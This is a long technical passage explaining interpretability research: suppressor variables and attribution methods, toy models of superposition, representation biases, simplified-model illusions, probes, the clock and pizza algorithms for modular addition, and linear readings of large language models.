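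### Replacing weights with covariances

Their remedy is to measure how each input varies with the model's output. If ŝ is the output, the activation pattern gives each input the value

Cov(xi, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. For a linear model with weights w, the covariances are Σw, where Σ is the table of covariances between the inputs. If s and d each have variance 1, then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. For x1 − x2 this gives

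x1: 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1
x2: 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x1 contains the signal. The pattern is also (1, 0) for the classifier that gives x2 twice the weight.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a backward model because they map the data to the signal, and the pattern a forward model because it describes how the signal appears in the data. The directions that read a feature differ from those that write it in the same way. Converting one into the other requires the covariances of the inputs as well as the model. Neuroscientists still use the conversion. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) applies it to models that predict a person's characteristics from the connections between 400 brain regions.

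The pattern can also mislead, but in the opposite way from the coefficients. Suppose a third sensor records x3 = s + e, where e is independent noise. The model x1 − x2 is already perfect, so it can ignore x3.

| Input | Coefficient | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = s + d | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = d | −1 | 0 |
| x3 = s + e | 0 | 1 |

Someone who relied on the coefficients would wrongly conclude that x3 contains no signal. If they instead used the pattern to find out which sensors the model needs, they would protect x3, which the model does not use, and neglect x2, without which the model would output s + d.

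### What attribution methods report for the same model

Feature-attribution methods score each input's importance, often for one prediction at a time. Many are meant for networks, but on a linear model several return the coefficients or something close to them. The simplest uses the gradient, the Jacobian of a single output, which for a linear model is the list of weights. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat ReLUs, so they also return the weights. LIME fits a linear model to outputs at points sampled near the input, so it approximately recovers the weights too.

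SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. It adds the inputs in every possible order and, for each input, averages how much the expected output changes when that input is added. The usual version fills in the inputs not yet added with random values from the data, as if the inputs were independent. Another version estimates them from the inputs already present.

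Take s = 1 and d = 2, so that x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output of x1 − x2 is 1. If s and d are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores are:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, estimating missing inputs from the others | 1.25 | −0.25 |
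| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients average the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input and multiply it by the distance moved. Permutation importance measures how much the average squared error rises after shuffling one input's values across the data.

The score of −0.25 shows that even a method that accounts for correlations can credit a suppressor. From x1 = 3 alone, the best guess for s is 1.5. Learning that x2 = 2 corrects the guess to 1, a change of −0.5. SHAP gives x2 half of this correction because x2 comes after x1 in only one of the two orders. This is a reasonable account of how x2 helps, but an input that is direct evidence for a lower s could get the same score.

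Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive general formulas for two classes and two inputs, where only x1 is informative. If the noises in the inputs have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w2 / w1 = −c·σ1 / σ2

The suppressor's weight can therefore exceed the informative input's by any factor if σ2 is small enough. Whenever c is not zero, the gradient, LIME, both versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all assign importance to the suppressor.

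Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, also involve the suppressor. In the sensor example, if the model's decision changes when the output crosses zero, the closest point to (3, 2) on that boundary is (2.5, 2.5). Half of the change is therefore to x2, even though changing a patient's heartbeat would not affect s.

The activation pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero. So do FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with one input, and one variant of Shapley values based on correlations with the target. All three use the statistics of the data as well as the model, but the second version of SHAP does too, so using the data isn't enough by itself.

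### Scoring the methods on linear data

Formulas for two inputs might not carry over to larger models, so Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, ran a benchmark with small images. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and is a weighted sum of three parts:

- a signal that depends on the class and appears in the upper left and lower left
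- a distractor of random strength that appears in the upper left and upper right
- noise that is correlated across pixels.

The upper right contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost perfect.

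The main score was the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with signal receives more importance than a randomly chosen pixel without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, four methods scored close to 1: the activation pattern, FIRM, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to networks. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, scored moderately. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. In one data set, permutation importance and relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right of the image, which has no signal, than to the lower left, which has signal and no distractor.

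It is unsurprising that the covariance methods scored well, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically related to the class, and covariance measures exactly that in linear data. The low scores are more informative, because people do read attributions as information about the target. LIME's developers suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a prediction of flu by looking at which symptoms led to it. A doctor who sees a suppressor among those symptoms could wrongly reject a good model. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, and Wilming and colleagues say the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

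### Whether an explanation should credit a suppressor

One could reply that an explanation of a model should credit suppressors, because the model uses them. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output of x1 − x2 changes from s to s + d. Anyone who maintains the model needs to know this, and the activation pattern doesn't show it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. For that purpose, a nonzero score for x2 is correct.

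The reply is much weaker when someone uses the explanation to judge whether the model is sound or fair. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may subtract an age-dependent baseline. A person who sees that the model puts weight on age could conclude that age affects the disease, or that the model discriminates by age.

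Removing the input could then make the problem worse. Suppose that in the sensor example x2 is age and x1 is blood pressure. The model's output, x1 − x2, is uncorrelated with age, but x1 alone has a correlation of 0.71 with it. If a regulator ordered the developer to delete age from the model, its predictions would become correlated with age. The regulator can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the model exploits age or corrects for it.

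The output of such a model is unaffected by the suppressor, x2, only as long as x1 moves together with x2, as it does in the training data. If x2 changes alone, because of a fault or tampering, the output changes too. Haufe and colleagues therefore go too far when they also question whether it makes sense to say that the model "uses" the suppressor, on the grounds that its output does not vary with it.

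The most common test of an attribution, often called a faithfulness test, is to remove the inputs with high scores and check whether the model becomes less accurate. This test can't settle the dispute, because Wilming and colleagues prove that removing a suppressor also makes the model less accurate. The test shows whether the model relies on an input, and a model can rely on an input that carries no information about the target by itself. So the poor benchmark results seem to be evidence mainly against a common way of interpreting attributions, not against attributions as descriptions of a model.

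### Why covariances fail on XOR

The activation pattern works if every informative input varies with the output on its own, but interactions can break this condition. Suppose s1 and s2 are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the target is the sign of s1·s2. This is a continuous version of XOR, because the target depends on whether the signs differ. Knowing s1 alone doesn't help predict the target, since s2 is as likely to be positive as negative, and the same is true of s2. Each input has zero covariance with the target, so the pattern is (0, 0), even though the two inputs together determine the target. We therefore can't distinguish an interacting input from a suppressor by looking at one input at a time.

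Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine the two problems by adding a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d
x2 = s2 − d
x3 = d

The function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2, so its sign gives the target, and x3 is a suppressor. Its slopes are s2 for x1, s1 for x2 and s1 − s2 for x3. The suppressor's slope is therefore zero only where s1 equals s2. When s1 and s2 have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the suppressor has the steepest slope of the three inputs.

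For example, let s1 = 1, s2 = −2 and d = 2. The inputs are then (3, −4, 2) and the output is −2.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP, with missing inputs set to 0 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| PatternLocal | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

LIME gives the same scores as SHAP here if it switches inputs off by setting them to 0 and weights every combination equally. A reader of the SHAP scores would conclude that x3 is evidence for a positive output, as strong as any in the example. This conclusion would not even carry over to other input values, since the slope for x3 is −3 at s1 = −2 and s2 = 1. In a linear model, a suppressor at least has the same coefficient everywhere.

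PatternLocal is the remedy that Gjølbye and colleagues propose. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear model near the input, as LIME does.
2. Using training data near that input, compute the covariance between each input and the output of the linear model.
3. Divide by the variance of that output.

If the linear model has weights w1, w2 and w3, the covariance for x3 is the variance of d times (w1 − w2 + w3). With the slopes above, the sum in parentheses is s2 − s1 + s1 − s2, so the covariance is always zero. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

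The exact zero depends on computing covariances over the whole data set. In a very small neighborhood, the data vary by about the same amount in every direction, so the covariances are proportional to the gradient and x3 again gets a nonzero attribution. Unlike a linear model, a nonlinear one requires choosing a neighborhood wide enough to show how the inputs vary together but narrow enough for a linear approximation to fit.

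### Scoring the methods on nonlinear images

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a larger benchmark from 64 × 64 pixel images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. In one class, both are brighter or both are darker than the background, and in the other, one is brighter and one is darker. Another task has one shape per image, moved and rotated at random. The backgrounds are pure noise, smoothed noise or photographs, and each task has 40,000 images for each type. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels vary together, so background pixels near a shape become suppressors.

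Clark and colleagues scored sixteen attribution methods on networks that had learned the tasks. No method was best overall, and most did worse with smoothed backgrounds than with pure noise. On the XOR and moving-shape tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all did worse than a simple edge detector, which ignores the model. The shapes have fairly clear outlines, though, and Clark and colleagues caution that those in the moving-shape task stand out more than objects in realistic images would.

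The XOR task also makes it harder to define the right answer. Each shape is brighter than the background equally often in both classes, so no single pixel has a statistical relation to the class. The pixels of both shapes therefore fail the criterion from the linear benchmark, although Clark and colleagues count them as important and say that this agrees with the criterion. They only know that the shapes matter because they designed the images. Wilming and colleagues had already noted that in nonlinear tasks the information may lie in how inputs depend on one another.

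Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the same kinds of images, with networks that were at least 90% accurate. They compared eleven methods, including edge detectors, mainly by how far the importance each method assigned would have to move across the image to match the pixels that truly mattered. PatternLocal did best on XOR and on moving shapes, except that edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed backgrounds. It also did better than other methods on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, where edge detectors lost their advantage because the lesions have no clear edges.

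Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on images for which they knew the right answer, which ordinary users don't have, so these results show what PatternLocal can do with well-chosen settings. PatternLocal may have benefited more from this tuning than LIME, because it adds a second fit with its own settings. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the input, and a pixel has to represent roughly the same thing from one image to the next, which is plausible for aligned brain scans but not for ordinary photographs.

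### Problems that linear models share with networks

Correlated inputs make both linear models and networks harder to interpret, and simplifying a model doesn't remove the problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that additive models are also affected, and that a model with few nonzero weights may still need suppressors to be accurate. To learn about the target from any of these models, a person has to know how the inputs vary together.

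For a linear model, one table of covariances is enough to convert the coefficients into a pattern that holds for the whole data set, and the coefficients themselves describe exactly how the model uses each input. For a nonlinear network, both the pattern and the way the model uses each input can change from one example to the next, and covariances with single inputs can miss an interaction between inputs entirely.

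Explanations also differ more between networks on nonlinear tasks. On the linear task, Clark and colleagues found that attributions were usually about equally accurate for a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network (a type designed for images). On the nonlinear tasks, the two networks could both classify well but have very different explanations. Attributions were more accurate for the convolutional network when the shapes moved, and for the fully connected network when they stayed in place.

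## Experiments on small networks built to have known features

Benchmarks with synthetic data fix which inputs matter, but they don't show how a network stores what it computes from them. To study that, researchers train small networks on tasks whose features they have chosen, then check whether common tools such as PCA find those features. The tools often miss some of them, and a description that fits a network on familiar inputs can fail on new ones.

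### When training produces superposition

The proofs about storing features show that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, but not that training leads to this. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and others tested it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated lists of n features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network had to compress each list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

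h = Wx
output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and the network reads the feature along the same direction. The term b is a list of constants. Training minimized the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers set for that feature. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU, which makes it a linear model.

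With five features of different importance in two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were zero:

| How often each feature is zero | What the ReLU network stores |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

The linear version stored only the m most important features, however sparse they were, much as PCA would. Elhage and others saw the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions. As sparsity increased, superposition began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones.

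A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. The network can store one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x1 − x2, and read them as ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which is the hidden layer of the distance network. If only one feature is active, both readings are exactly right. If both are active, each reading is off by the smaller of the two strengths. When each feature is active with probability p, the average squared errors, summed over the two features, are

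p/3 − p²/4  if the network drops one feature
p²/3  if it stores them in opposite directions

Storing the two features in opposite directions therefore gives less error than dropping one when p is below 4/7. If both features are always active, superposition gives four times the error of dropping one, but if each is active a tenth of the time, dropping one gives about nine times the error of superposition. Without the ReLU, the same weights give an error whenever either feature is active, and the total error is at least twice that of dropping one.

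Elhage and others trained ten networks for this case at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Each feature either had its own dimension, shared one or was not stored. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, as a similar calculation predicted. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features' directions formed separate groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and others found some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their setup.

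Tests with correlated features are probably more relevant to language, where many features occur together. If two features always appeared together, the network gave them perpendicular directions when it had room. With less room it placed them side by side, and with less still it stored only their first principal component, a blend of the two. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, but directions from different groups overlapped. If large models do the same, a researcher who studies texts on a single topic might find little superposition, and PCA might work fairly well on those texts.

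The experiment started a line of theoretical work, including the bounds on how many features a network can store and read. But most of these toy networks only had to copy features they received as inputs, whereas a language model has to compute its features from words. Elhage and others also trained some networks to compute absolute values while their features were in superposition, but still said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

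### A feature that the network computes perfectly and PCA misses

In the toy networks, importance and sparsity determined how a feature was stored. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that how hard a feature is to compute also matters. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features through separate outputs:

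- The easy feature was the value of one input.
- The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends XOR to four inputs.

The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned to output both features without error on new lists. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. Each feature determines one output, so this difference does not reflect their importance.

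A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster contains both values of the hard feature, mixed. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components and passed the result to the output layer, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Ordinary training therefore produced a milder version of the (10a, 0.1b) example.

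To confirm that the weak signal mattered, the researchers took the average difference between representations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input. Its answer about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change because the representations of its two values were closer together.

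### Why the hard feature gets less variance

One cause is learning order. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. While it was learning the hard feature, the variance due to the easy one kept growing. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one afterwards, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

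The other cause is that networks can represent a nonlinear feature in several natural ways that are not equivalent. For example, to compute the XOR of two inputs, one network might have a unit for "at least one input is 1" (OR) and another for "both inputs are 1" (AND), and subtract the second from the first. Another network might have one unit for "only x1 is 1" and one for "only x2 is 1", and add them.

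| Inputs (x1, x2) | OR, AND | Only x1, only x2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No formula can convert one representation into the other. The OR and AND units have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their values don't show which input was 1. The "only" units have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear feature doesn't have this problem, because its natural representations are all linear transformations of one another.

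This also makes XOR look weaker than it is. If the four inputs in the table are equally likely, XOR accounts for only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though the units compute only XOR. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs that have the same XOR.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement, this time attributing to the hard feature all the variance that could be predicted from the 16 possible patterns of its four inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together seem to explain most of the difference. However, the second measurement requires knowing which inputs belong to the hard feature, which nobody knows for a large model.

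### How general the variance gap is

The gap also appeared in Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and in networks for images. A feature present in 10% of the training data had less variance than an equally hard one present in 50%. But the gap sometimes reversed. In one task, ResNets, which are image classifiers with connections that skip layers, gave more variance to an object's shape than to its color, although they learned color faster. Small networks trained with Adam, a common training method, and with a moderate share of units randomly switched off during training gave slightly more variance to the hard feature by the end. So low variance doesn't reliably show that a feature is hard to compute, either.

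t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. With enough easy features, it showed very clear clusters for those and no longer revealed the hard one. A reader of such a plot would see good evidence of structure and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Comparisons between networks had the same problem. Researchers often call two networks similar if pairs of inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. By this measure, a network trained on hard features could look more like a network that computed only easy features than like another network trained on the same hard ones.

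High variance still has consequences. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features predicted the label very reliably, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. PCA had also correctly identified a feature that the network used. *Representation biases* therefore concludes only that analyzing representations may not give a complete understanding of a network. The analysis can show some of what the network computes, but a list of the strongest signals may leave out much of the rest.

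### Simplified models on familiar and new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's representation by keeping only a few of its components before they try to explain it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on inputs unlike the training data.

The experiments used Transformers, which read a sequence of symbols and collect information from earlier positions through a step called attention. For each position, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more weight the network gives to information from that earlier position.

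Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After `( [ ] {`, for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is `}`. The trained networks seemed to use a method much like one a person might program, in which the first layer computed how deeply nested each position was and the second searched for the most recent bracket at the right depth.

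The networks were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On nesting deeper than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time. The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in two ways:

- They projected the queries and keys onto a few directions, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They chose the directions from 1,000 training sequences.
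- They replaced the spread of attention weights with one-hot attention, which gives all the weight to the best match.

The simplified network, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who tested the simplified network only on familiar patterns would have concluded that it was faithful to the original and underestimated how well the original handled new ones.

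One-hot attention had the opposite fault. It closely matched the original network on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so an explanation based on it would exaggerate how well the network handles unfamiliar depths. Choosing a better sample of data can't fix this, because the simplification doesn't depend on any sample.

The four-dimensional version probably failed because the strongest directions encode coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. Finer distinctions seem to lie in weaker directions, and the network relies on them more for unfamiliar sequences. With eight directions, the simplified network made much the same mistakes as the original at ordinary depths, often attending two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, it failed in cases the original got right. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting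 the directions to a wider range of sequences might help. But this might still lose a feature that has little variance, the problem Lampinen and colleagues found.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer Transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three levels deep. They tested the models on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one attention head at a time. A head is one of several attention steps that run side by side in a layer.

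The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, but there was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on any one head.

The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. In the most extreme case, keeping only 16 of a single head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in unfamiliar languages. This head seems to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Predictions of spaces and standard Java keywords were much less affected. So simplification seems most likely to mislead when a network has to retrieve one exact item, and less likely to when many local clues point to the same answer.

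### Probes on new combinations of features

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's representation. Because they choose the feature in advance, the probe can find it even if it has little variance. But superposition can make a probe that is perfect on its training data fail on new combinations of features.

The three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, are enough to show this. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the probe has to say whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The best probe multiplies the representation by (1, 0.58), adds the two products, and answers yes if the result exceeds 0.5. The result is as follows:

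| Active features | What the probe computes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | strength of 1 |
| 2 and 3 | minus the strength of 3 |
| 1 and 3 | strength of 1 minus strength of 3 |

The probe makes no mistakes on the two combinations in the training data. On the new combination it is right only 62.5% of the time, and it misses three quarters of the cases where feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The information is still there, since the nonlinear rule of subtracting the smallest reading recovers all the strengths.

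In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 50 to 10,000 features. They tested on combinations of features that they had left out of training. They compared probes with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large set of directions and rewrite each representation as a sum of a few of them. They also tried classical sparse coding, which finds the few directions that best reproduce each input by solving a separate optimization problem for it.

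When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave sparse coding the true directions, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the probe. With more features, it was less accurate than the probe. At 5,000 features, its learned directions had an average overlap of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

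Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw representation. The main fault was in the directions they learned. Sparse autoencoders estimate which features are active in a single pass, and replacing that pass with sparse coding while keeping the same directions barely helped. More training data didn't fix the autoencoders' directions, although it did fix those learned by classical sparse coding when there were 100 features.

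The methods could not reliably find the true arrangement of features at larger sizes, although nothing in that arrangement made the task impossible. The simulated representations were also easier to analyze than real ones in some respects, because they were exact linear sums of known features.

### The clock and the pizza

A plot that shows the right features may not show what the network does with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They compared a one-layer Transformer with a version in which every attention weight had the same fixed value. Each network learned to represent each input number as a list of numbers, and for both networks a PCA plot of these lists shows the inputs arranged in a circle.

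Earlier research had found that such networks add numbers as one adds hours on a clock. Each number is an angle, and the network adds the two angles. In terms of coordinates this requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A Transformer can multiply using its attention weights, but the version with fixed attention weights can't. Zhong and colleagues found that the fixed-weight version instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. They named this the pizza algorithm because the answer depends on which slice contains that point.

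An ordinary clock face shows how the average can reveal the sum. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, once we subtract 12 where necessary. Their averages all lie on the line from 2 to 8 through the center. Every other sum has its own line. To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double an angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

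and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The method fails for opposite numbers. The average of 1 and 7 is at the center of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

This weakness allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the algorithms apart. For inputs a and b, each network gives every possible answer c a score. On a circle where neighboring numbers are an angle w apart, the predicted scores are

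clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the distance between the inputs fully determines the score, to 1, where it has no influence. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary Transformer. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

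The fixed-attention network makes up for its weak spots by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary Transformer needed only three to be fully accurate. The circles in the PCA plots were therefore real and useful, but they did not determine which algorithm a network used. Researchers had to measure the outputs and change the representation to tell the two algorithms apart.

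### Disagreement about the same two networks

Later work has questioned whether the algorithms are as different as they seem. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the angle-doubling step only by running every possible input through the ReLU layer, and tries to explain how the layer performs that step. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines both kinds of network and concludes that they share a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from several remainders.

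Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that the clock algorithm arises in ordinary training. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one said to use the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm. They grouped the units that respond to the same circle and applied PCA to each group's weighted sums before the ReLU. In both networks, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled the disc of averages that the pizza algorithm predicts.

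They also prove that the points should form this disc if each unit adds a wave in a to an identical wave in b. If the two waves are instead shifted independently, the points form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Neither condition can produce the clock's pattern. The proof depends on these assumptions about the units, so the measurements have to show that real networks meet them.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the attention step in the "clock" network does not do the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues attributed to it. The two networks still differ measurably in how their outputs depend on the distance between the inputs. Whether this difference makes them two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. The networks have one layer and only 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers had every weight, yet they still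 disagreed about how to interpret the networks more than two years later.

### Computation on encrypted representations

In principle, a representation can reveal nothing about the computation. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case in *Representation biases*: homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it.

Hidden addition can be done by hand. The numbers 5 and 9 can be hidden by adding the secret numbers 20 and 41 and keeping the remainders after dividing by 59, which gives 25 and 50. Someone who doesn't know the secrets can still add 25 and 50 to get 75, or 16 after subtracting 59. The owner of the secrets subtracts their sum, 61, from 16 and adds 59 to get 14, which is 5 + 9. If the secrets are random and new each time, the hidden numbers look random too, so no plot or probe could recover 5 and 9 from them.

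Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, so it can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate result encrypted. A system can therefore compute with features in an orderly way even though its representations look meaningless to anyone without the key.

Homomorphic encryption shows that computation doesn't logically require a readable representation, but it is weak evidence about trained networks. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push networks toward simpler formats. A network's last hidden layer can't be fully encrypted, because one linear step has to turn it into a readable answer.

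### Whether the results apply to large models

A small network can compute a feature perfectly even when a plot of two principal components shows no trace of it, so a feature's absence from such a plot is not enough to conclude that a larger network lacks it. The small experiments give only indirect evidence about how often this happens in large models.

Some of that evidence suggests that the problems get worse as networks get deeper. In the experiments with easy and hard features, deeper networks tended to have larger variance gaps. In the modular addition task, circular representations became rarer with depth. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers that solved the task had clearly circular representations, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their algorithms. The clock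 and pizza networks were therefore among the easier cases to interpret.

Tests on more realistic networks have given mixed results. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Thomas Fel and others examined ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ResNets learned simple features earlier, and these tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, although complex features also contributed. If that is right, strong signals may be a better guide to importance in practice than in an experiment designed to make all features equally important. Friedman and colleagues looked for two generalization gaps in code and found only the one for unfamiliar languages.

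No one has directly tested whether probes also fail on new combinations of concepts in natural text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied their methods to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but tested them only on texts similar to the training texts. They note that no public benchmark for language holds back known combinations of concepts. Building one would be difficult because researchers would have to know which concepts occur in every text.

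Friedman and colleagues' test is easier to apply to large models because it doesn't require a list of the model's features. A researcher who has simplified part of a large model can run the simplified and original versions on unusual inputs and compare their outputs. Differences would show where the explanation fails, although it could also fail on inputs the researcher didn't test.

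## How far a large language model can be read as a linear map

For any one prompt, a set of matrices can reproduce a large language model's output almost exactly. Golden (2025) computed such matrices for several open-weight models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. The matrices change with every prompt, and even for a single prompt they don't reliably give the effect of changing a word, so these models can't be read like linear models even one prompt at a time.

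### Freezing the nonlinear steps

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a fairly small model from Meta, each list has 3,072 numbers. The layers combine these lists into one output list, from which the model predicts the next token.

In many recent models, every nonlinear step has the form A(x)·x, meaning that it multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input:

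- **Activation functions.** Swish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, is x·sigmoid(x). The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so it works like a gate that lets through part of x.
- **Normalization.** This step divides a list of numbers by its typical size.
- **Attention.** This step adds up information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on how well queries match keys.

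Golden runs the model on a prompt and treats every gate, size and attention weight as a constant, fixed at its value for that prompt. The remaining steps are all linear, so they collapse into matrices, just as a stack of layers without activation functions does. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix for each token:

output = J0x0 + J1x1 + … + Jkxk

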